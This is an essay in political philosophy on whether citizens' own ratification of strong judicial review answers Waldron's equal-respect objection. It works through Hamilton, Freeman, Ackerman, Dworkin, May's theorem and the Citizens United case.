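# Does Popular Ratification Reconcile Judicial Review of Rights with Equal Respect for Citizens?

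## What is the equal-respect objection to judicial review?

In judicial review of legislation, courts test laws against a constitution or a bill of rights. In many democracies, a court that finds a law contrary to rights can refuse to apply it, and the legislature cannot restore the law by passing it again. Defenders say this protects individuals and minorities. Critics object that it gives a few unelected judges the last word on contested moral questions. One old reply is that the citizens chose this arrangement themselves when they made or amended their constitution. How well that reply works depends on exactly what the critics are objecting to.

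The US Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 barred corporations and trade unions from using their general funds to pay for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The Act passed the House of Representatives by 240 votes to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. In 2010, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this restriction violated freedom of speech. Both sides cared about free speech. Supporters of the Act thought corporate money could drown out other speakers and corrupt the people it helped to elect, while opponents thought that rationing political speech was itself a violation of the right. *Five to Four* (Waldron 2014) compares the three votes and points out that the House, the Senate and the Court all decided by majority.

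A citizen who backed the Act won in both houses and then lost by one judge's vote. To get her way, she needed a different Court or a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. The equal-respect objection is that such an arrangement denies citizens an equal say on rights about which they reasonably disagree. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, wrote the best-known version of the objection.

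### The power he objects to

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court exercised strong judicial review. Under strong review, a court can strike down or refuse to apply legislation that it finds contrary to constitutional rights, and ordinary legislation cannot override its decision. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) argues only against this strong form. In Britain's weaker form, judges can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the statute stays in force, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to change it. New Zealand's judges, as Waldron described them in 2006, had even less power. They could strain to interpret a statute consistently with the country's Bill of Rights, but a declaration from them had no legal effect on Parliament.

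Canada is hard to classify because its courts can refuse to apply a statute, but its legislatures may pass a law "notwithstanding" many of the rights in the Canadian Charter. Waldron counts Canada as having strong review because legislatures rarely use this power. Under the stricter definition above, the formal override means that Canada does not have strong review for those rights, though the practical difference is small.

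Much of the power of strong review comes from entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary statute. If Congress could rewrite the First Amendment by a simple majority vote, it could have overridden *Citizens United* with another Act.

### Four assumptions

Waldron limits his argument against strong review to a society that meets certain conditions. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, with universal adult suffrage and a legislature that deliberates before it votes. It also has independent courts in good order, with mostly unelected judges. Most of its members take individual and minority rights seriously, and they have adopted a bill of rights, but they persistently disagree in good faith about what those rights amount to.

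Waldron assumes a society committed to rights partly to answer the frequent charge that opponents of judicial review must be sceptics about rights. He expects its legislature to pass both just and unjust laws, and people to disagree about which are which.

The objection depends mostly on its assumption about disagreement. Reasonable disagreement is disagreement in good faith that persists because the question is hard, not because one side is selfish or ignorant. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that conscientious people will reach different conclusions on many important questions even after free discussion. Rawls hesitated to apply this idea to questions of justice, but Waldron applies it there. This does not make Waldron a relativist, since he accepts that there may well be a correct answer about, for example, corporate spending on elections, even though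 people can reasonably disagree about what it is.

A bill of rights does not remove the difficulty either. The First Amendment plainly bears on election spending, but people who accept every word of it still disagree about what it forbids. Waldron thinks drafters often choose bland words precisely to get past such disagreements.

Waldron accepts that his argument does not hold where an assumption fails. His main example is a minority that faces prejudice and is too isolated to build coalitions. Even then, he does not automatically conclude that courts should decide, since judges may share the prejudice. Some readers will think this exception covers much of the real world, and Waldron has doubts about the United States, whose drawing of electoral districts he calls disgraceful.

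*Citizens United* is an imperfect illustration for a related reason, which is that incumbents wrote the Act regulating elections and may have been protecting themselves. Waldron's general view is that it still matters who decides, even when the decision is about the democratic process itself. Nobody would accept excluding women from a decision about electoral rules on the ground that the decision was about democracy. This does not remove the suspicion about incumbents. But that suspicion is a doubt about whether American institutions are in good order, so it affects where the argument applies rather than whether it is sound.

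### The citizen who loses

People who disagree about rights still need common rules to live under. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about whether the decision violates rights. They need a procedure that both sides can accept before they know who will win.

A decision procedure is legitimate, in the sense used here, when one can give citizens who reject an outcome good reason to accept how it was reached. Sociologists use the word differently, to describe whether people in fact go along with a procedure. People may go along with one even when there is no good answer to their complaints about it.

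Waldron tests procedures by imagining a citizen who has lost and reasonably still disagrees on the merits. She asks why those people should decide and she should not, and why the ones who agreed with her were not given more weight.

Suppose she opposed the 2002 Act and asks Congress why its members got to decide and why her side didn't get more weight. Congress can answer that its members won elections in which her vote counted as much as anyone else's. It can add that giving extra weight to the 189 representatives who voted her way would have meant giving less to the other 240, and so less to the citizens who elected them. Citizens choose legislators by majority vote and legislators choose laws the same way, which together approximates a majority vote of the whole citizenry. Each person gets the greatest say that is compatible with an equal say for everyone else.

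Institutions can approximate political equality poorly. Wyoming, for example, has as many senators as California despite having far fewer people. But Waldron asks only that institutions be reasonably fair, that they aim at political equality, and that people can criticise and reform them when they fall short of it.

Now suppose that she supported the Act and puts the same questions to the Supreme Court in 2010. If she asks why these nine justices get to decide, the answer is that elected presidents nominated them and elected senators confirmed them. Waldron grants that this counts for something but calls it "staggeringly inadequate", because justices, unlike legislators, do not have to go back to the voters.

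The word "inadequate" depends on his further claim that legitimacy is partly comparative. A procedure's defender must show that it is fairer than another available procedure that might have decided the other way, not just that it has some merit. The alternative to the Court in this case was Congress, not a hereditary monarch, beside whom the Court's democratic credentials might look respectable. The same test applies to any further credential that a defender offers for the Court, including a popular vote.

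### Majority decision and May's theorem

To say that majority voting gives everyone an equal say sounds almost too obvious to need proof. There is a proof, though, and it is useful to see what it does and does not establish. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group that chooses between two options, where each member may favour either option or be indifferent. Majority decision, he showed, is the only rule that meets four conditions:

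- It is decisive: every pattern of votes yields exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- It treats voters equally: if two people exchanged ballots, the result would stay the same.
- It is neutral between the options: if everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse.
- It responds positively to votes: if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

In a hypothetical vote by five citizens on a limit to election spending, Ana, Ben and Cal vote for the limit, and Dee and Eli vote against it. Hansen (2009), in slides that reuse May's title, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, gives rules that each break just one of May's conditions. Three of those rules fit this example.

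| Rule | Result at three votes to two | Condition that the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision | The limit passes | None |
| Dee's vote counts twice | A tie, three to three | Equal treatment of voters |
| The limit needs a two-thirds majority | The limit fails | Neutrality |
| Only a unanimous vote settles anything | A tie | Positive response: if Dee changed sides, it would still be a tie |

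If the rule treats voters equally, only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the votes are level, two against two with Eli indifferent, and the rule declares the limit the winner. If every vote were reversed, neutrality would require the limit to lose. But the count would still be two against two, so the result could not change. This contradiction shows that level votes must produce a tie. By positive response, one extra vote for the limit then makes it win, and further votes keep it winning. By neutrality, the same holds for the other side.

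The result holds only for two options. With three or more, other methods also meet the conditions, including plurality voting and adding up rankings, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a passage that Hansen reproduces. Legislatures choose among many possible drafts of a bill, so the theorem fits their final yes-or-no vote better than the bargaining before it.

More important for judicial review, May's proof does not depend on who the voters are. A five-to-four vote among nine justices satisfies all of his conditions, as would one among nine strangers. We can use the theorem to choose a voting rule once we have decided that certain people ought to count equally, but the moral argument has to come from our reasons for that decision.

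Waldron thinks the argument from equality is clear for citizens. They have to live under the law, and each has a claim to count as much as anyone else in making it. Legislators get their claim to equality from the people they represent. Justices, he says, represent nobody and sit on the Court to do a job.

*Five to Four* looks harder for a defence of majority voting among judges. Efficiency does not justify it, since tossing a coin is quicker. The paper also considers the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of three judges has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority of them has a 0.648 chance, and the figure rises with more judges. But the defence has to persuade the person who has just lost, and she probably thinks that the justices who outvoted her side are more likely to be wrong than right on this subject. When judges' average chance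 of being right is below one half, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right.

The best fairness argument Waldron can find for majority voting among judges is that giving Justice Ginsburg's vote less weight than Justice Scalia's would slight the people who elected Bill Clinton in 1992 compared with those who elected Ronald Reagan in 1984. He admits that this is pretty indirect. A bare majority is also not the only workable rule for a court, since Nebraska requires five of its seven supreme court judges to agree before they can hold a statute unconstitutional.

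This argument is clever, but the equal-respect objection does not depend on it. Waldron himself says that the missing justification is a puzzle and does not discredit judicial review. Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who was Waldron's chief opponent on these questions, replied that one can consistently want a court to check a legislature's majority and accept a bare majority on the highest court, since no court sits above it. The objection would still apply to a court that struck down laws only when all nine judges agreed, because it concerns why those judges should decide at all.

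### An equal say and a good decision

Waldron argues separately that courts are not especially good at deciding questions of rights. He distinguishes reasons that concern the outcome of a procedure from reasons that concern the process, and illustrates the latter with a parent and child on a bus. The parent is entitled to decide whether to discipline the child, even if a fellow passenger would decide better.

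On outcomes, he complains that judges spend their effort on texts and precedents and little on the moral question. In the fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, he finds only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive rights in relation to privacy. When the House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, the ethical arguments filled around a hundred pages of the official record, and opponents of the bill praised the way their views had been heard.

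One good debate, held with party discipline suspended, is a small sample. The American record is also mixed. Defenders of the courts cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, while Waldron cites about 170 labour statutes that American courts struck down between 1880 and 1935. He concludes only that the evidence on outcomes is inconclusive.

He needs only that modest conclusion, but his argument depends on it, because he allows that if courts were clearly better at working out what rights people have, this would weigh very heavily in their favour. The equal-respect objection is therefore serious, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Someone who believes that courts protect rights better has a reason to accept an unequal say, but this does not show that the say is equal. The ratification reply is more ambitious because, if it works, it shows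 that citizens who chose judicial review are not treated unequally.

### What respect means

Respect here means recognizing a citizen's claim to take part in decisions that bind her. It is different from courtesy and does not require anyone to think well of her opinions. Dworkin had described the benefits of political participation as consequences, in that having a vote confirms people's standing and helps them see the results as partly their own. To Waldron, this sounds like a headmaster listing the advantages of a school council. His citizen asks how anyone dares to exclude her from a decision that binds her, and her complaint would stand even if the exclusion did her no harm.

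Waldron gives the grounds for this objection in an earlier essay, *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*. He argues that calling someone a bearer of rights already expresses some confidence in their capacity to think responsibly about how their own interests relate to other people's. The same capacity qualifies people to take part in politics, so it would be odd to trust citizens with rights but treat them as unfit to decide what those rights are. When a society disagrees and needs a common decision, each person therefore has a right to take part in making it on equal terms.

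Some who share the conclusion do not accept this account of the insult. In *The labors of justice*, Jeffrey Howard, a political theorist at University College London, starts from two objections by the philosopher Niko Kolodny. The first is that excluding people need not imply that their interests matter less, since someone could favour rule by judges because it serves everybody's interests better. The second is that even if exclusion implies that people will vote for injustice, that may be true, and acting on a justified belief is not obviously an insult. Howard thinks that both objections succeed, and that Waldron usually relies on the versions of the account that they defeat.

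In Howard's own view, respect is owed to citizens as agents of justice. Every moral agent has a duty to help build and maintain just institutions, and much of that work consists in settling and enforcing the law. To exclude someone from the work is to tell her that justice is none of her business, even though she has a moral duty to pursue it. For Howard, this kind of respect does not require a good opinion of her judgement, because she can have the duty even if she is bad at the work.

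The two accounts differ on how much decision-making power citizens may hand over. Howard treats an equal say as a default that citizens may depart from when doing so would advance justice. He gives the example of monetary policy, which the United States Congress entrusted to the Federal Reserve in 1913. He adds that citizens should normally authorise such departures democratically and must remain free to end them. Someone who holds his view could welcome a court that citizens had chosen for good reasons, but would start to worry once entrenchment made that choice hard to undo. Waldron's losing citizen has a complaint as soon as the court decides a question on which she had a claim to an equal say.

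### The ratification reply

In 2006, Waldron devoted a single paragraph to one version of the reply, that judges merely enforce what the people decided when they adopted a bill of rights. He answered that the people adopted only abstract words, which left the disagreement about what those words require unresolved. His answer seems right against that version, since the citizens who ratified the First Amendment did not settle whether a corporation may pay for a broadcast about a candidate.

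A stronger version of the argument claims only that citizens chose a court to settle such questions. Waldron's short answer does not address this version, because "who is to decide?" is the question citizens are supposed to have voted on. He had criticised the argument before. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* he notes that Dworkin once relied on the American people's choice of judicial review, but later held that the practice is favourable to democracy whoever chose it.

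The ratification reply is that judicial review is democratically legitimate because citizens chose it when they made or amended their constitution. Its first two premises are factual claims whose truth varies by country, and most of the rest are moral claims.

1. In making or amending their constitution, the citizens chose to give a court the final decision on disputed questions of rights.
2. Each citizen had an equal say in that choice.
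3. When the court strikes down a law, it carries out the citizens' choice and does not overrule them.
4. A procedure that citizens chose through an equal say treats them as equals, even if it gives them no equal say in the decisions that follow.
5. The choice has the same force for citizens who came too late to take part in it.
6. The choice also gives citizens who reasonably opposed it good reason to accept the court's authority.

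Therefore, strong judicial review that citizens have chosen in this way treats them as equals, and a citizen who loses in court has good reason to accept how the court reached its decision.

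## Why might citizens' own choice of judicial review answer the objection?

### Enforcing the people's instructions

The oldest version of the ratification reply comes from Alexander Hamilton. In *The Federalist 78*, published in May 1788, a few weeks before New York's convention met to vote on the proposed US Constitution, he argued for giving federal judges permanent tenure. He thought judges would need independence because they would sometimes have to declare laws void. People had a worry close to Waldron's, that this power would put judges above the elected legislature, since whoever can void another body's acts must be superior to it.

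Hamilton answers that legislators are the people's agents, and that the constitution sets out what the people allow those agents to do. An agent who acts against it acts without authority, and to deny this would place the agent above the people he acts for. A judge who finds that a statute conflicts with the constitution therefore follows the people's instructions over their agents'. This does not place her above the legislature, since the people rank above both.

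When judges cannot reconcile two statutes, they apply the later one. Hamilton argues that this rule holds only between acts of equal authority, so it does not let statutes override the constitution, even though nearly all of them are later. Similarly, a shop manager can replace her own old instructions, but she cannot replace the owner's standing orders.

He also thinks nobody should presume that legislators are the judges of their own powers unless the constitution gives them that role, because the role would let them substitute their will for that of their constituents. Interpreting law is the courts' job, he says, and the constitution is law.

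This last step matters for the ratification reply, whose first premise is that citizens chose to give a court the final decision. As a post in National Review points out, Hamilton does not trace the power to particular words in the Constitution, though he could have tried Articles III and VI. He infers it from the nature of a written constitution. So he shows, at most, that the people chose limits on Congress and that courts are the sensible body to enforce them. People could ratify those limits without deciding who should enforce them.

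Hamilton dismisses too quickly the worry that judges will follow their own preferences. He says that they could do the same when they interpret any statute, so the worry, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no separate judges at all. But a court's misreading of the constitution is much harder to correct than its misreading of a statute, even if the two are equally likely. The legislature can replace a misread statute with a clearer one, whereas a misreading of the constitution stands until the court changes its mind or the people amend the text.

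*The Federalist 78* contains a second argument, which Whittington (2002), in *An “Indispensable Feature”?*, distinguishes from the one about agents. Majorities sometimes get carried away, and independent judges can resist them until better information and calmer reflection prevail. Hamilton accepts that the people may alter or abolish their constitution, but holds that it binds them until they do so by "some solemn and authoritative act". Before then, legislators may not depart from it, even if they know that most people want them to.

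In Whittington's reading, Hamilton's court corrects passing mistakes and does not oppose permanent majorities. The idea that a court might have to oppose them became central only after the Civil War, when race and industrial conflict changed what people feared from majorities. Whittington also sees a practical problem in that a court with this power will probably always believe that the people are about to agree with it, and Congress has no formal procedure for telling it otherwise.

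That seems to me the main weakness of the second argument as a defence of strong review. If the aim is to give people time to calm down, a power to delay legislation would be enough, as would a Canadian-style override that the legislature could use after reconsidering. Under strong review, the court's decision stands even if the legislature still disagrees ten years later.

Hamilton's picture of one people and its agents also does not fit a federation neatly. Whittington notes that the Supreme Court has been most active against state laws, and that many of its famous rulings of the 1950s and 1960s brought outlying states into line with national opinion on issues such as racial segregation and contraception. In those cases the Court sided with a larger majority against a smaller one. This makes the rulings look less undemocratic, but it is a different defence from Hamilton's, because the national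 majority that agreed with the Court in 1965 was not the people who had ratified the Constitution.

### Choosing a court as equals

In *Constitutional democracy and the legitimacy of judicial review*, Freeman (1990) starts from the people who make a constitution. He contrasts this with Hamilton's argument, which starts from an existing constitution and, on Freeman's reading, rests on the separation of powers and the nature of judicial authority.

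Critics of judicial review usually define democracy as a form of government with equal political rights and majority rule. By that definition, a court that overturns majority decisions looks undemocratic. Freeman thinks democracy is more basically a form of sovereignty. He draws on the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau, Kant and Rawls, in which political authority begins with free, equal and independent persons who all share the original authority to decide how to govern themselves. In a passage quoted in *The Democratic Nature of Judicial Review* (Hudes 2020), he describes such persons as exercising "their original political jurisdiction to make the constitution". This is constituent power, the people's authority to make or remake a constitution. It differs from powers held under a constitution, such as the power to elect a legislature.

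Citizens' equal votes in ordinary politics therefore depend on their equal membership in the sovereign body, and that equality also requires certain basic rights. A majority could use its votes to pass laws that undermine some citizens' equal standing. Citizens who foresaw this could choose judicial review as one way to guard against it. A court that struck down such a law would maintain the same equality that gives the legislature its authority.

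Freeman describes this as a shared precommitment, which can be compared to a person tying her own hands. Zurn (2002), in *Deliberative Democracy and Constitutional Review*, reads him as starting from Rawls's principles of justice and treating a constitution as an advance commitment to limits that keep majority decisions legitimate. Freeman considers judicial review one mechanism among several, appropriate only under certain conditions.

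Freeman says that free and equal persons *could* choose judicial review, which can be true even where nobody ever voted for it. In Rawls's theory, the choice of principles by free and equal persons is a thought experiment for testing whether people have good reason to accept an arrangement. The United States could pass such a test even though no clause of its Constitution expressly gave the Supreme Court the power to strike down an act of Congress, which it first did in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803).

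So Freeman does not need a vote, but I think the ratification reply does. If we tell the citizen who lost in *Citizens United* that, as a free and equal person, she could have agreed to let the Court decide, she can answer that she could equally have agreed to leave the question with Congress, and that nobody asked her. A hypothetical choice can show that an arrangement is acceptable, but not which of two acceptable, incompatible arrangements we should adopt. Because Waldron's test of legitimacy is partly comparative, she may ask why she has to live under this one.

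An actual vote gives her an answer. Citizens disagreed about which of two acceptable arrangements was better, and they settled it by a procedure in which her vote counted as much as anyone else's. Congress could give the same kind of answer to a citizen who opposed the 2002 Act, except that here the vote was about who should decide rather than about election spending.

A popular vote would do much less to justify judicial review without the other half of Freeman's argument. Levinson, in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution*, observes that the logic of popular sovereignty allows the people to authorise a small group, "perhaps even a king", to decide for them, and he names Thomas Hobbes as the greatest theorist of that point. Freeman's citizens set up a court for a narrower purpose, to protect their equal status. The best version of his argument probably uses hypothetical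 choice to rule out arrangements that equals could not accept, and actual choice to select from the rest. It is weakest in assuming that equals could accept strong review, because a court with the last word gives citizens an unequal say on some of the questions they care about most.

### Two tracks of lawmaking

Freeman's argument leaves it unclear what would count as a real exercise of constituent power. A vote with low turnout and a confusing ballot paper would be weak evidence of one. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman offers a fuller account in *We the People* (1991). González-Ricoy, in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (2013), treats Ackerman's account as the most representative version of the argument from popular choice.

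Ackerman uses the term "dualist democracy" for a system with two tracks of lawmaking. On the ordinary track, elected representatives pass statutes while most citizens pay little attention. The representatives rely heavily on bargaining, and the majorities they form are fragile. On the rarely used constitutional track, citizens become deeply involved, argue at length and reach broad agreement on fundamental matters. Ackerman finds three great periods of constitutional lawmaking in American history: the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s. The New Deal is a surprising inclusion because its supporters changed the constitutional order mainly without formal amendments. For Ackerman, the depth and breadth of popular involvement matter more than the legal form.

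They also explain why a constitutional decision outranks a statute. In González-Ricoy's summary, such a decision has authority when it meets conditions of inclusion, engagement, deliberation and consensus. A statute passed in an ordinary session of Congress rarely meets them. If representatives could override the constitutional decision by a simple majority, a less authoritative decision would undo a more authoritative one. Judges prevent this while most citizens are busy with other things.

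Ackerman thereby fills a gap in Hamilton's argument. Hamilton assumes that the people spoke in the constitution and that only their agents speak in statutes. But the people also vote in congressional elections, so Hamilton needs to explain why a vote in 1788 should express their will better than a vote last November. Ackerman can answer that the people had thought harder about the question in 1788. He can also answer Waldron's comparative test directly by arguing that Congress, in ordinary times, is the body with the weaker democratic credentials.

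How convincing this is depends on whether ordinary politics is as thin as he describes, and some of it is. Whittington mentions laws that Congress passed with little thought and never expected to survive in court. He adds that legislators may be happy to let judges handle a controversy such as abortion for them.

But Britain in the 1960s is an awkward case for Ackerman. Parliament liberalised abortion, legalised homosexual conduct between consenting adults and ended the death penalty for murder, all by ordinary statute. Waldron says that wide public deliberation accompanied each change and that serious debate in the House of Commons reflected it. By Ackerman's standards, these laws have at least some claim to the authority of a constitutional decision. Yet under strong review, a court that finds a statute contrary to rights can strike it down whether it followed years of national argument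 or a late-night bargain. If the quality of popular involvement gives a decision its authority, judges should take it into account for statutes as well as constitutional provisions, and it is hard to see how they could measure it.

A further complication is that Ackerman did not think his own two-track system was the best one. In 1994 he wrote that dualist democracy "is not the best form of government available for modern society". González-Ricoy points out that Ackerman meant mainly to explain American constitutional history, and that when he turned to what would be best, he favoured entrenchment on the German model. Germany's constitution protects certain principles, including human dignity, from any amendment. No right has that protection under Ackerman's two-track system, so a sufficiently large and thoughtful movement could repeal freedom of religion for a minority, and judges would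 then have to enforce the repeal.

One can accept all this and still think dualism correctly explains where ratified rights get their authority. But if rights bind legislatures because the people adopted them, the people can also repeal them. Anyone who uses Ackerman's theory to defend courts must therefore either accept that the people can repeal any right, or argue on some basis other than the vote that some rights should bind even a united and well-informed people.

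### A poll and a public debate

Ackerman's great moments are rare, which raises the question of how a country that has never had a bill of rights could get one democratically. Ronald Dworkin took up this question for Britain in *Freedom's Law* (1996). He argued that a bill of rights would not impoverish British democracy, because the great majority of British people wanted one. González-Ricoy reports that Dworkin cited a finding that 71 per cent of British people believed in 1986 that a bill of rights would improve their democracy.

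His argument uses the democratic objection's own premise against it. If the majority ought to decide, and it decides that it wants judges to enforce a bill of rights, then refusing would violate majority rule.

Dworkin took the 71 per cent in the poll as a sign of support that the country ought to test in an intense period of public debate before adopting a bill of rights. He did not think the poll alone settled the matter. A bill of rights restrains temporary majorities, so it would be odd to base one on a poll that may record the opinion of a temporary majority. If the support survived the debate, he thought, the democratic objection would be self-defeating.

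The debate would also have had to make clear what people were choosing. A person can want freedom of speech and privacy written down without wanting judges to strike down Acts of Parliament, so the 71 per cent is weak evidence of how many people would have supported strong review. Britain later separated the two when the Human Rights Act of 1998 created its weaker form of review. Lord Bingham, then one of the country's most senior judges, said that the Act gave the courts a "wholly democratic mandate", and the claim is easier to accept because Parliament can withdraw that mandate by a simple majority.

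Even if a well-informed majority chose judicial review, that choice would answer only some critics. Dworkin's argument answers critics who object that judges frustrate the will of the majority. But Waldron's losing citizen complains that she has lost her own equal say on rights, and it does not obviously help her that most other citizens were willing to give up theirs.

Dworkin's broader defence of judicial review does not depend on who chose it, so a popular vote matters less to it. In a passage of *Freedom's Law* that Waldron quotes, Dworkin says that democracy neither requires nor forbids giving judges the last word. Yet he concedes that if experts could overrule Parliament on income tax, citizens would lose some self-government even if the experts always chose fairer taxes. So he does not think good results are enough to make rule by experts democratic. If he is right that democracy is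 neutral about who has the last word on rights, a popular vote has a modest but useful role as a fair way for a country to choose between two democratic systems, much like its role alongside Freeman's argument. Waldron denies that the two systems are equally democratic, so for him the vote cannot be a choice of that kind.

### Who decides what the text means?

Hamilton and Ackerman both rely on the idea that judges enforce what the people have already decided. Whether this is true depends on how specific that decision was.

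Suppose a landlord tells her letting agent not to accept less than 1,500 dollars a month for a flat. If he accepts 1,200, her accountant can cancel the deal and truthfully say that he is carrying out her instructions. But suppose she told the agent simply to charge a fair rent, and the agent thinks 1,200 is fair while the accountant does not. If the accountant cancels the deal, he is acting on his own view of fairness. The landlord's instructions did not settle what rent is fair, so both men can claim to be following them.

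Hamilton's examples of limits on the legislature, the bans on bills of attainder and ex post facto laws, resemble the instruction about 1,500 dollars. Bills of attainder are statutes that punish particular people without trial, and ex post facto laws make conduct criminal after the event. If Congress passed a statute declaring a named man guilty of treason, few people would doubt that it had exceeded its powers. Hamilton says judges must void acts contrary to the constitution's "manifest tenor", which suggests he had plain violations in mind. He was writing three years before the United States added the Bill of Rights, with its much broader language about free speech and cruel punishment.

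Most modern disputes resemble the one about a fair rent. In 2003 the highest court of Massachusetts held that the state's marriage laws, which limited marriage to a man and a woman, violated guarantees of due process and equal protection in the state constitution. A citizen could fully support those guarantees whether or not they agreed with the decision. This is why Waldron, in his reply to the Hamiltonian argument, calls the abstract terms of a bill of rights at most "popularly selected sites for disputes". Somebody other than the people who chose those terms has to settle later generations' disputes about them.

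This problem is even more serious for Ackerman, because he relies so heavily on the quality of popular deliberation. However carefully Americans debated freedom of speech in the eighteenth century, the authority of their decision does not automatically extend to a ruling on a question they never considered.

A Hamiltonian might respond by asking judges to do less. Waldron quotes at length from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion case. Scalia argued that the public had mostly left the Court alone when people thought judges were doing lawyers' work with texts and traditions. If judges were really making value judgements, he said, people would see that their own were just as good.

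Judges who struck down only plain violations would fit Hamilton's argument well, but they would give up much of the power that critics and defenders are arguing about. Text and history also don't always produce agreement. In *Citizens United*, Scalia joined the majority and argued that the original understanding of the First Amendment supported its decision. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, argued that the same history supported the opposite conclusion.

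Another response is that the people can amend the constitution if a court misunderstands them. They would still be in charge if they could overrule the court easily, but Waldron points out that entrenchment makes the judges' reading a default that opponents must struggle to dislodge. In the United States, thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment. A ruling can therefore stand for decades against the wishes of most citizens, so its survival is poor evidence that they endorse it.

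The most promising response is to accept that judges have to fill in the details and to look for a democratic way of doing so. The dissertation *Liberal Constitutionalism and Democratic Reason* shares Freeman's view of democracy as a form of sovereignty, and argues that judges must interpret rights by methods that have their own democratic justification. It proposes Rawls's idea of public reason, which restricts judges to reasons that all reasonable persons could accept as democratic citizens. A judge could not, for instance, decide a case by appealing to her church's teaching.

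Such a rule would exclude some bad grounds for decisions and might make losing easier to bear, but someone would still have to choose. Both sides in *Citizens United* could give reasons that the rule allows, and nine judges who all followed it could still split five to four.

Waldron's reply does less damage to Freeman's argument, in which citizens choose an institution as well as a list of rights. But it does mean that a defender of the Court cannot tell the citizen who lost in 2010 that the people had already decided her case, though he may be able to say that they chose the judges' office and gave it the last word.

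## Does winning a popular vote make an institution democratic?

Suppose that, after a long public debate, a country's citizens voted in a fair referendum to give a court the last word on rights. The judges would not have seized their power, but the ratification reply would still depend on its fourth premise, that a procedure chosen through an equal say treats citizens as equals even if it gives them no equal say afterwards. Waldron thinks this kind of argument confuses two questions, and he uses the example of a vote for a dictator to separate them.

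### The elected dictator

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), in a passage that González-Ricoy quotes, Waldron imagines a people voting to experiment with dictatorship. Democratic principles might give us a reason to let them do it, he says, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". González-Ricoy sets the argument out as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. In outline:

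1. Assume that a measure is democratic whenever the people adopt it by democratic means.
2. The people could use those means to take the vote away from a group of citizens.
3. It would follow that taking the vote away from them is democratic.
4. That is plainly false, so the assumption is false too.

A better voting process would not make the result democratic. The vote could have full turnout, a year of debate and the agreement of nine citizens in ten, enough to satisfy even Ackerman's standards for constitutional lawmaking, and the excluded group would still have no vote afterwards.

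The dictator is a counterexample to the general rule that winning a popular vote makes an institution democratic, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Anyone who wants to call a court democratic therefore has to point to something about the court besides its origin. The argument doesn't imply that judicial review is as bad as dictatorship or much like it, since a court that can only strike down laws cannot raise an army or set taxes.

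Some defenders of judicial review, such as Lever in *Democracy and Judicial Review*, argue that judges, no less than legislators, can embody democratic forms of representation, accountability and participation. Lever also concedes that the virtues of judicial review are controversial and often speculative. If she is right, a court could be democratic even if the country never voted for it, so her argument replaces the ratification reply more than it repairs it.

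### Popular sovereignty and democracy

Waldron argues that people confuse democracy with popular sovereignty. Popular sovereignty is the principle that the people may choose their form of government, democratic or not, while democracy is one of the forms they may choose. Waldron cites Thomas Hobbes, who advised strongly against democracy but, like other early modern writers, had no doubt that only the people could choose a constitution.

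The distinction is familiar from smaller associations. Suppose the members of a housing co-operative have always set the annual fee by vote, and one year they vote to let the treasurer, Maria, set it from then on. Members who opposed the change now have a reason to pay what Maria asks, but the members no longer set the fee by vote.

An institution can also be democratic even if it was not adopted democratically. Waldron imagines that British politicians cannot settle a long quarrel over proportional representation, and that the Queen announces that the country will now use the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. New Zealand settled a similar question with two referendums, separated by a year or so of public education and debate. Even if the Queen's system really is more democratic than the old one, it would be strange to say that her method of choosing it was therefore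 just as democratic as New Zealand's.

Waldron aims this example at Dworkin, who had come to rely on results rather than the people's choice. Dworkin considers a court that strikes down a law against flag burning because the law violates a right that democracy requires. If the court is correct about what democracy requires, Dworkin argues, the community becomes more democratic. If the court is mistaken, democracy suffers, but no more than when a legislature makes the same mistake. Waldron replies that Dworkin has confused a decision *about* democracy with a decision made *by democratic means*. Even when judges impose a correct answer, citizens lose some self-government.

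Waldron claims only that there is a loss, even when the ruling is correct. He grants that a correct ruling also has democratic value to weigh against that loss, so a country could gain overall.

He also concedes, in the passage about dictatorship, that if the people want a regime of constitutional rights, they should have one. An opponent of judicial review who loses the referendum therefore can't ask officials to ignore the result and can only campaign to reverse it. This concession could matter in many countries, since González-Ricoy reports that 101 of the 106 constitutions ratified between 1985 and 2008 gave courts final powers of review, though ratification does not always involve a popular vote.

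It would be hard for Waldron to concede less, because he thinks the procedure by which people will govern themselves is one of the first things on which they demand a voice. A critic who overrode their choice of a court to protect their equal say would deny them that say on an unusually important question.

Morris argues in *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty* that we should understand and justify democracy without appealing to popular sovereignty. Waldron's concession could probably stand without that idea, because it depends only on the claim that citizens should vote as equals on their institutions, not on the existence of a single body called "the people" that holds supreme authority.

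Popular sovereignty can also count against a court. Waldron (2002), in *Judicial Power and Popular Sovereignty*, accepts judicial review for the sake of argument and asks whether judicial supremacy is compatible with the popular-sovereignty foundations of the American constitution. The question applies even to a court that citizens chose, because if everyone must accept the judges' reading of the constitution, the judges have considerable control over what counts as the people's choice.

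### Rights that are not about politics

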